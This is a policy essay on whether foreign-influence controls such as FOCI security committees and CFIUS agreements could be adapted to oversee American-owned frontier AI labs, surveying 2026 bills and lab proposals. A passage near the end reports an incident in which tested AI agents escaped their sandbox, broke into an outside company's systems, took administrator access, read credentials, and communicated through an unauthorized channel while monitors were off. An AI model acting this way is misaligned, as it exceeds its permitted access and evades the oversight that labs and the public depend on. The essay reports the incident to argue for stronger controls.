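# Using foreign-influence controls to oversee American-owned AI labs

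## What are foreign-influence controls, and why consider them for American-owned AI labs?

Foreign-influence controls are conditions that a government places on a company's ownership and management because a foreign person or state has a stake in it. In the United States they come from two systems. The first applies when a company that does classified work for the government has foreign owners, lenders or partners. Officials call such ties foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The second is the review of foreign investments by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments and White House offices chaired by the Treasury. Under both systems, officials can shape who sits on a company's board, what its owner may see and who may inspect its premises, while the owner still collects the profits.

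A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may create a catastrophic risk even if it has no foreign owner. A catastrophic risk here is a risk of mass harm from an AI system, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Whether the government should have the same kind of presence inside such a lab depends a good deal on what officials designed foreign-influence controls to do.

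### Companies that hold government secrets

FOCI (foreign ownership, control, or influence) controls are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order established to protect classified information held by contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an American company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. Officials then consider factors including any record of espionage against American targets, the size of the foreign stake, and whether a foreign government is behind it.

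A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it adopts measures that satisfy the responsible agency. For defence contractors, that agency is the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The measures get stricter as the foreign owner's power grows, and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives simple examples of the milder ones.

| Foreign owner's position | Arrangement | What the owner keeps |
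|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to name a director (a British citizen with 10%) | Board resolution | Its shares and votes, but no access to classified information |
| A right to a board seat, without control (a Danish company with 25%) | Security control agreement | Its seat, alongside at least one outside director who is a US citizen with a security clearance |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business, but no unauthorized access to classified information |
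| Effective control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | The profits, and a say over a handful of major decisions |

The arrangements in the last row, voting trusts and proxy agreements, go furthest. Three American citizens with security clearances and no earlier tie to the company or its owner take over the owner's votes and join the board. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the assets, pledge the company's stock, merge, dissolve the company or file for bankruptcy. In the words of the Code of Federal Regulations, the owner ends up "solely retaining the status of a beneficiary". The main difference between the two is that in a voting trust the owner also hands over legal title to the shares. In both, the government approves the people who cast the votes but doesn't cast them itself.

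FOCI review has recently begun to extend beyond classified work. Goodwin (2024), a law firm, noted that only contractors on classified work used to face it, and that a Pentagon instruction of May 2024 widened it considerably. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) would add the wider requirement to defence contracts above $5 million, and the department estimated that about 37,740 companies could be affected. Ordinary commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official found a risk to national security, so a lab that sold the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else would normally be exempt. Companies would still have to mitigate only foreign influence, so a wholly American company would have to file the disclosure form but would have nothing to mitigate.

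### Foreign investors in American companies

A deal, rather than a contract, triggers a CFIUS review. When a foreign investor seeks control of an American business, or certain smaller stakes in one, the parties usually notify the committee, and officials can open a case if the parties do not. A review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation generally takes up to 45 more. Officials may clear the deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can block the purchase or order the buyer to sell. Conditions commonly take the form of a national security agreement, a contract in which the parties accept security terms in return for clearance.

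The committee gained these powers over time. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) describes the CFIUS of 1975 as essentially an observer of foreign investment. The committee gained a role in blocking acquisitions in 1988, and wider reach and more resources in 2018. It can now set conditions on a company's governance and inspect the company for years afterwards. Public alarm drove part of this growth. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* points to the September 2001 attacks and the 2006 fight over a Dubai company's plan to acquire operations at six American ports.

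The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2024) that the number of mitigation agreements had risen roughly fourfold in a decade. New agreements have since slowed. According to the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), the share of cases that officials cleared with mitigation fell from about 14% in 2022 to about 8% in 2024, and the CFIUS figure for 2025 is about 7%. But old agreements remain in force, and at the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements or sets of conditions, so most monitoring happens through reports, audits and the company's own security staff. Stationing an inspector permanently inside a lab would be much more intrusive than the monitoring most companies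 under CFIUS conditions experience.

### The logic behind both systems

Both systems treat foreign ownership as a conflict of interest. A foreign owner may want to do things that the American government opposes, such as sending technology home, learning which weapons the Pentagon is buying, or cutting off a supply at a bad moment. Forbidding foreign ownership altogether would mean losing the capital, so the government allows the investment but removes the owner's ability to act on the conflicting interest. That ability comes from control of the company, so the owner can usually keep the dividends.

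FOCI requires less evidence about the owner than CFIUS does. It resembles the rule that a judge who owns shares in a company must not hear its case, which applies without any evidence that the judge would rule dishonestly. The British shareholder and the Danish company in DCSA's examples come from close allies, and they still face restrictions. CFIUS must base any condition on credible evidence of a risk, which it analyzes in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It defines threat by the "intent and capability of a foreign person" to impair national security. Even when the owner is foreign, CFIUS can impose controls on a company's governance only if it also finds that other laws provide no adequate way to address the risk.

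### Four tools, and what each gives a government

Four tools could make the journey from foreign-owned companies to domestic labs.

A security committee is a standing board committee of government-approved members that oversees security. Any contractor under one of the FOCI agreements in the bottom three rows of the table must have one, and its members must ensure that breaches are investigated promptly and reported to the authorities.

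A designated director is a board member whom the government appoints or must approve. FOCI outside directors and proxy holders are examples. CFIUS agreements may also require a security director, or an observer who attends board meetings.

A resident monitor is a government or government-approved inspector with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and premises. CFIUS uses a looser version, in which independent firms monitor or audit the company and report to the agencies.

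A special share, or golden share, gives its holder vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the share's economic value. It is the least common of the four in the United States, although the US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker.

These tools are easier to judge if one considers information, the power to stop a decision, and ownership separately. A monitor supplies information but cannot stop anything. A single designated director hears what the board hears but has only one vote and can be outvoted by the others. A security committee can block a decision only if the company's rules require its consent. A special share can block only the decisions listed in its terms, and its holder may learn too late that such a decision is coming. A government could own a tenth of a company's ordinary shares and collect a tenth of the dividends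 without having a board seat or any right to see a safety test. Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps the economic value while other people have control.

The distinction also affects how much each tool burdens a company and its owners. A right to information takes away some of the company's secrecy and uses staff time. A veto can make the company lose a product or a year's lead over a rival, and a transfer of shares directly costs the existing owners money.

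### Lab A and the argument for transfer

Lab A is an invented American-owned company worth $400 billion, with no prospective foreign buyer. It has trained a model much stronger than anything it has released, and its managers want to use the model in the company's own research, to write code and run experiments towards the next generation of models. Using a model in a lab's own work, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Some members of the safety team think the test results justify going ahead with precautions, while others think the tests cannot rule out serious harm. Because no customer is involved, people outside the company may not hear of the decision until long after the managers have made it.

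In its simplest form, the argument for applying these controls to American-owned labs is that Lab A's owners also have a conflict of interest, whatever their nationality. They stand to gain a great deal from faster research. If the model helps someone cause a catastrophe, the shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, while the harm could run well past $400 billion and would fall mostly on people who own no shares. If the state limits a Danish shareholder's control because that shareholder's interests may diverge from the public's, it has a similar reason to limit control at Lab A, where the divergence could matter more.

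Labs themselves have provided some support for this. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal oversight within eight days of each other. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development, and predicted that this would increase competitive pressure among developers and create problems that "existing institutions are not equipped to address". This is a striking concession from a frontier lab, although OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting a federal regime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading of the plan, found that OpenAI had specified how the plan would override other laws in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the scheme would depend on.

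This argument alone does not justify a presence inside the company. Chemical plants, airlines and banks also have owners who would not bear all the harm from a disaster, and the United States usually responds by regulating them from outside. Anthropic's plan took this approach, with a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's. An inside presence is justified only if outside regulators would see too little or act too late. Internal deployment is the best support for that claim, because a lab may be well into the risky use of a model before there is a product for a regulator to test.

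### The first objection

An obvious objection is that Lab A lacks the features that justify these controls, including the legal trigger. FOCI mitigation requires a foreign interest, and CFIUS requires a transaction with a foreign investor. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, describes the president's existing powers over AI as powers over foreign access to it, and observes that software given away freely by its developers falls outside the investment rules because there is no transaction. A lab that runs its own model on its own computers falls outside those rules for the same reason.

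The other missing feature is the presumption that the owner might mean harm. CFIUS officials look for a foreign person who might, and each of the eight categories in the CFIUS risk matrix, from cybersecurity to technology transfer, starts from that person's intent and capability. Lab A could cause harm without anyone there intending it, because loyal and careful managers can still be mistaken. Treating them like agents of a rival power would be insulting and, more importantly, would misdescribe the danger.

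Supporters of extending FOCI to American-owned labs can answer that it never depended on disloyalty, since it also restricts shareholders from allied countries. I think they are right that a conflict of interest is enough to justify some check. But FOCI's structure fits Lab A badly in two other ways. It protects information that belongs to the government, whereas the model belongs to Lab A. It also shields a company from its owner while trusting the company's American managers, some of whom sit on the security committee. At Lab A, those managers' judgement is in question, so a faithful copy of FOCI would restrain the shareholders but leave the decision about the model with the managers.

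These controls also depend on consent. A contractor that dislikes its FOCI terms can give up classified work, and an investor that dislikes its CFIUS terms can drop the deal. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either could not find adequate conditions or proposed conditions they would not accept. Companies agree to outside directors and inspections because they want the clearance or the purchase. Lab A is seeking neither, so officials would need either a new statute or the power to withhold something else the lab wants.

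## Who has proposed putting government inside AI companies, and on what terms?

No one appears to have published a proposal to apply FOCI rules to labs without a foreign owner. Politicians, researchers and lab chiefs have proposed separate parts of such a regime, such as government evaluators on the premises or public directors on the board. Several of them had other aims, such as giving the public a share of AI's profits.

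### A ladder of government control

In 2024 two researchers used the term "soft nationalization" for a process in which government control over private labs grows gradually without a transfer of full ownership. They thought an outright takeover was unlikely, partly because some of the labs' parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each. They expected officials to use policy levers one at a time as national security concerns grew, and they listed thirteen groups of levers, most of them ranging from mild to drastic.

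Three of the groups concern power inside the company. The oversight options range from monitoring data and inspections to permanent government liaisons, modelled on the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. The management options start with advisers and go up to a joint public-private management committee, board seats (from one to all) and government approval of senior executives. The ownership options start with a minority holding of perhaps 10% to 25%, followed by a special share, and then a majority holding or a full purchase.

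The researchers offered all this as a forecast and wrote that they were not recommending any of the levers. They also agreed with a reader that "soft nationalization" was too strong a name for monitoring alone.

In one of their invented scenarios, China pulls ahead in autonomous weapons in 2029, and Washington puts its own directors on the labs' boards to make sure they speed up defence work. This is awkward for people who want these tools for safety, because directors can use their seats to hurry a dangerous model along as well as to hold it back. The duties attached to a board seat therefore matter as much as having one.

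### Half of the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has made the most far-reaching proposal. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would leave the government owning 50% of each AI company.

The companies would pay by issuing new shares. If Lab A had 100 million shares, it would have to issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%. On paper, the existing owners' holding would fall from $400 billion to $200 billion. Whenever Lab A issued more shares, even to pay its staff, the government would receive a matching number. The government would also receive half of every class of share, so if a founder held shares with extra votes, the government would hold just as many of them.

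A seven-member commission within the Treasury would cast the government's votes. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would elect as many directors as its shares allowed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had earlier promised the government "equal representation" on each board.

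These directors would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders can normally sue directors who sacrifice the company's interests for an outside cause. The bill would protect the commission's directors from such suits, even when the five goals conflicted with the company's financial interests.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could defeat a resolution that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. An evenly split board would work similarly, since a tied vote normally fails. The public directors could therefore block a plan to use Lab A's new model internally, but only if the plan came before the board. Managers make many such decisions without asking the board, and the bill would not require them to ask.

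Another clause, which bars the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, could make it harder to slow AI down. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow the technology, but a commission that told its directors at every lab to delay the same kind of training would arguably be coordinating competitors. It could slow one lab without that risk, but a rival might then overtake that lab.

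The bill also reaches well beyond frontier labs, to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, and it counts data centres, computing hardware and advanced robotics as AI businesses. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. Catastrophic risk is a small part of the bill's purpose. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, covers the money as much as the risk, including a first annual payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in the country.

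The Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) describes a proposal by two of the centre's affiliates, who share Sanders's aims but would have public institutions build and run their own AI models. That would give the public a democratically controlled AI developer, but would not let it see inside Lab A.

### A small stake

President Trump has also discussed "partnerships" with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in which the federal government would share the profits, according to *AI*, an American Action Forum paper that opposes public holdings in AI companies. Vice President Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred this to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

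OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a stake in the company. In early July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares, and added that OpenAI hoped other labs would do the same. The shares might go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children created by a 2025 law, or into another fund for households.

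A 5% stake wouldn't give the government control of shareholder votes, and the reported terms include neither a board seat nor a veto. If the shares went to households, officials might not vote them at all. The stake could still affect safety decisions. When the offer became public, the White House was already deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a shareholding would give the government a vested interest in that choice. The government would have a financial reason not to use the influence it already had over OpenAI.

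A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, and public reports have not shown them going further. A deal would probably require Congress to act, because the government took its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act and has no similar law for AI labs. The American Action Forum adds that Congress would have to set up a fund and choose an agency to hold the shares. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour with the administration.

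### Evaluators inside the lab

The proposal closest to a resident monitor comes from the House of Representatives. On November 19, 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The sponsors promise mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

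The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. This directly addresses Lab A's situation, because an evaluator would test the model before the managers put it to work on research.

The evaluators could not halt anything. The Commerce Secretary could, but Hashim and colleagues describe this as a power to block a model's release, so it may not cover internal use. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates frontier models (renamed CAISSI in 2026), require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully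 automated AI research. If they are right, the government could stop Lab A from handing its research over to the model, though it might still allow the model to help under supervision.

Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. An evaluator who arrives that late would miss the decision Lab A faces now, and probably several similar ones.

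Two competing bills would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models. Since the government evidently doesn't need officials inside a company to stop a release, the argument for inside evaluators has to be that they would learn more or learn it sooner.

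Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants evaluators inside labs. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists them among five principles for federal legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The evaluators would have access like an employee's but no power to block training. Amodei would give the government the power to block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has already admitted outside evaluators voluntarily, and a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

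Anthropic's record makes it hard to know how much weight to put on this. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked only that each developer have at least one independent evaluator review its tests and risk reports. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Amodei's essay followed a month later and goes considerably further, but he calls it an early outline, and it has no legal text. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stronger laws, but called the standards Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate".

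Lab chiefs agree more on outside testing than on who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared three of their proposals in summer 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that CAISI could not block a model under the plan, and that a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline.

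### Nationalization as an option to study

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill includes the word "nationalization" but would not nationalize anything. It would have the Department of Energy test any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

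If the tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would have to draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, takes the clause as a sign that the sponsors are serious about superintelligence, though the clause only requires the department to list options.

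The bill's immediate powers are also narrower than one might expect from the fines. It would bar developers from deploying a model commercially unless they take part in the testing program. According to Biometric Update, the ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, so a model could apparently do badly in the tests and still go on sale. Lab A's use of its own model in internal research would probably not count as commercial deployment.

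By December 2026 none of these bills had become law. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. The White House has moved faster, and its AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

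### The free-market case against

Free-market critics have focused on public ownership. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that a government cannot oversee an industry impartially if it owns shares in it. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the public's holding. A purchasing office might favour the company the government partly owned, and a president might put political pressure on a lab and call it stewardship of the public's investment.

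They don't think voluntary deals avoid the problem, since a lab that needs federal contracts and permits can't easily refuse. They also consider the Sanders levy an unconstitutional taking of property.

The point about neutrality is strong, because the argument for overseeing Lab A also rests on a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of the company would share the other owners' interest in moving fast. Under the Sanders bill, the money available for annual payments would rise and fall with the labs' market value, and voters who relied on a $1,000 payment might object if a commissioner reduced it by holding back a model. Supporters can answer that the commission would owe its duties to the public, which would suffer the catastrophe, and that financial solvency is only one of its five goals. The government's conflict of interest would therefore be milder than a private owner's,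 but it would still exist.

DeHaven also objects to the comparison with Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that DeHaven points out that such funds hold revenue from resources governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's reply is in the bill, which treats AI as a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That argument is about who deserves the profits, and it gives no particular reason to think that shareholding is a good way to prevent accidents.

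The American Action Forum is more concerned about competition. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competitors. Government directors at rival labs would be different people, but they would all represent the same owner, which would have a reason to manage the whole industry instead of helping each company compete. Weaker competition might be welcome to someone worried about a reckless race between labs, but the government's influence could also make the whole industry follow one mistaken government judgement.

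Critics also appeal to history. Huddleston and DeHaven quote Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who credits America's lead in technology to policies that encouraged private enterprise and openness to new ideas. They compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in early favourites such as Yahoo.

Most of these objections are weaker against an evaluator who holds no shares. Evaluators have no dividend to protect, and if every frontier lab has them, the government isn't favoring one company. Huddleston and DeHaven would still prefer to start from existing law and deal with specific harms such as fraud or cyberattacks. That works best when people outside the company can see the harm, and with internal deployment they may not be able to. Evaluators do face another objection, which Axios attributes to critics of the lab chiefs'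 plans. Safety rules may end up protecting the biggest companies, because large labs already have the lawyers and technical staff for complicated oversight and start-ups do not.

The table lists the main proposals roughly in order of the power they would give the government.

| Proposal | Tool | Who would hold the power | Could it stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of all shares, with board seats | A seven-member federal commission | Yes, if the decision comes to a vote of the board or shareholders |
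| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside labs, and limits on the growth of capabilities | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Yes for a release, less clearly for internal use |
| Amodei's outline | Evaluators inside labs, and a government power over training | Evaluators would have access; the government could block | Yes for risky training, but the evaluators alone could not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing, with nationalization as an option to study | The Department of Energy | Only a commercial deployment by a developer that refuses to cooperate |
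| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of the company's shares | The federal government, or households through investment accounts | No |

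## How would a security committee work inside an AI lab?

FOCI law gives power to a committee of the company's own board, with members the government has approved, whereas most of the proposals above would give it to officials or to the government as a shareholder. Foreign-owned defence contractors already have these committees, and the committees' rules show fairly precisely what a lab would be agreeing to.

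### Who sits on the committee

The main rule is section 117.11 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online in the eCFR. The committee is officially called the Government Security Committee. Its members are the government-approved outsiders on the board (outside directors, proxy holders or trustees) and any company officers on the board who hold security clearances. The foreign owner's representatives are not members.

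The owner's power over the rest of the board depends on which of the four agreements applies. Under a security control agreement, one outside director may be enough. Under a special security agreement, the typical board in DCSA's guide has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two representatives of the owner, who can argue for a business plan but can't win a vote on their own. Under a proxy agreement, the owner has no representatives on the board, and the proxy holders can appoint or dismiss every other director. A voting trust works almost the same way.

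A company faces fewer limits on its access to sensitive material if its owner gives up more control. A company under a special security agreement may need an official finding that its access to the most sensitive material, such as top secret information, is consistent with the national interest. Companies under proxy agreements and voting trusts do not need this finding.

The special security agreement is the most plausible model for Lab A. A proxy agreement would put three approved outsiders in charge of a $400 billion company, even though nobody suspects its owners of disloyalty. A committee modeled on the special security agreement would let the owners keep running the business and remove only one defined subject from their control.

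Officials approve the outsiders but don't usually pick them. Under DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement*, the owner nominates the first three proxy holders and DCSA accepts or rejects them. When one leaves, the other two nominate a successor. The owner can veto a nominee without giving a reason. After three vetoes in a row, however, the third nominee can take the seat with DCSA's approval, unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct or, with DCSA's permission, for violating the agreement. The company pays the proxy holders, but nobody can change their pay terms while they serve.

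Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, say that companies can find it hard to remove a problematic outside director because the director may complain to the government about improper control. On a safety committee, that protection from removal would be much of the reason for having outsiders.

### What the committee oversees, and what happens after a breach

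The committee has the narrow job of making sure that the company has rules for protecting classified and export-controlled information and that people follow them. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* lists quarterly meetings among the outsiders' duties. A facility security officer does the daily work and advises the committee. Under the proxy template, the company can't remove that officer without the consent of the committee's chair. The template also requires the committee to approve commercial deals with the owner's other businesses, and a designated proxy holder to decide in advance whether the owner's staff may visit.

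The company and the other parties must promptly report any possible violation to DCSA. Once a year, the chief executive and the committee's chair send DCSA a joint report that must describe every act of noncompliance, including accidental ones, and what the company did to stop it happening again. DCSA then meets the committee to discuss whether the arrangement is working.

After a serious breach, the government can move the company's classified contracts to a competitor at the company's expense, cancel them, revoke its clearance, or bar it from all federal contracts. The Pentagon can also add safeguards beyond those in the agreement. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, said in *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) that it would withdraw its approval of outsiders who failed in their duties if national security required it, after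 giving them notice and a chance to respond.

Apart from criminal prosecution, the heaviest penalties all take away government business. That could ruin a company that depends on classified contracts. It would do much less harm to a lab that earns most of its money from ordinary customers, and Lab A would lose nothing if it does no classified work.

### The control plans, and versions for a lab

The agreement sets up the committee, while the detailed rules are in supplements that DCSA must approve. The supplements are meant to let the parties change the rules without renegotiating the whole agreement. This would suit AI well, since a rule about internal deployment could be out of date within months.

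The technology control plan and the electronic communications plan are the most important supplements. The table shows how a lab might adapt them and two others.

| Existing plan | What it does at a contractor | A possible version for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Technology control plan | Keeps foreign staff and visitors away from information they may not see, using badges, escorts and separate work areas | Names who may read, copy or move model weights, and requires a second person to approve any copy |
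| Electronic communications plan | Maps the company's networks, shows which ones the owner shares, and sets firewalls and monitoring | Maps every internal use of a model and the tools and networks it can reach, and names who reads the logs |
| Affiliated operations plan | Lists services and deals shared with the owner's other companies, many of which need approval in advance | Lists the safeguards on each model and who may weaken them, with the committee's consent in advance |
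| Facilities location plan | Keeps the company's staff out of the owner's buildings | Lists the data centres that may hold the weights |

The affiliated operations plan fits an AI lab least closely. A lab could still adopt its requirement to seek approval first, and apply it to any change that turns off a monitor or gives a model more freedom.

An incident at OpenAI in summer 2026 suggests what such plans would have to cover. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed it from the company's disclosures and other reports. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. A plan for protecting weights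 therefore has to restrict AI agents as well as employees, which requires controls beyond badges and escorts.

The incident also shows the limits of logging. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents talking to one another as early as May, but didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the evaluations involved. Even with a perfect network map every quarter, a committee would have missed all this unless someone competent was reading the traffic and had instructions to report it.

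OpenAI has since tightened its controls in ways that resemble the right-hand column. It cut back permanent access rights, set out to improve its security logs, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work and for any work involving Astra, then its most capable model family. So a lab can write and apply plans like these without a government committee.

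But a lab can rewrite a plan it wrote itself. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Breaking that framework can bring penalties under California law. But Not For Private Gain found that the framework mostly covers models released to outsiders, while OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. Internal use is what matters for Lab A, and OpenAI's promises about it have less legal force. Under FOCI, DCSA would have to approve the lab's plan.

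### Where the comparison breaks down

At a defence contractor, the committee tries to keep secrets from unauthorized people. The government decides what is secret and who may see it, so the committee only has to check that the company follows the rules. At a lab, the committee would have to judge whether the company's product is safe, with no agreed list to check it against. Lab A's model could be dangerous even if everyone with access to its weights was authorized.

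The old design is well suited to protecting model weights, which are valuable secrets that foreign governments might want to steal. A security committee could protect them in much the same way as it protects a missile design. Extending FOCI only this far would be fairly easy to justify, but it would not address most of the catastrophic risk from a lab's own decisions.

Committee members who are cleared to handle secrets may also lack the expertise to understand a safety evaluation. The Defense Security Service didn't require outside directors to have a particular set of skills, although it planned to consider whether nominees knew the company's industry and technology, and how they would balance the rest of the board. An agency overseeing labs could go further and require some committee members to understand machine learning.

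A security committee inside an AI lab would have to meet FOCI's independence rule, which bars people with any prior involvement with the company. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked at a frontier lab. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, put him on its safety committee in September 2026, but a strict reading of FOCI's rule would have kept him off. In 2018 the Defense Security Service said it could make exceptions for old or slight connections, and a committee for AI labs would probably need them often.

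A committee also can't make up for missing rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement, and work less well when any of these is weak. A security committee mainly helps with verification. The paper's strongest option depends on a new law, with inspections and the power to suspend a developer's operations. The paper also considered tying security standards to federal purchasing, as FOCI does, but noted that this would reach only developers who choose to do business with the government.

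### The committee OpenAI already has

Some labs have made their own arrangements, and OpenAI's is a useful comparison. In 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with the authority to delay a model's release. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. The committee's remit is much wider than catastrophic risk. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that it covers the whole range of safety and security issues raised by widely used AI systems.

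OpenAI's committee has some legal backing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Under these, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release.

The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models at other times. He said the company hadn't pushed back. This testimony is better evidence than a written charter, though the public doesn't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

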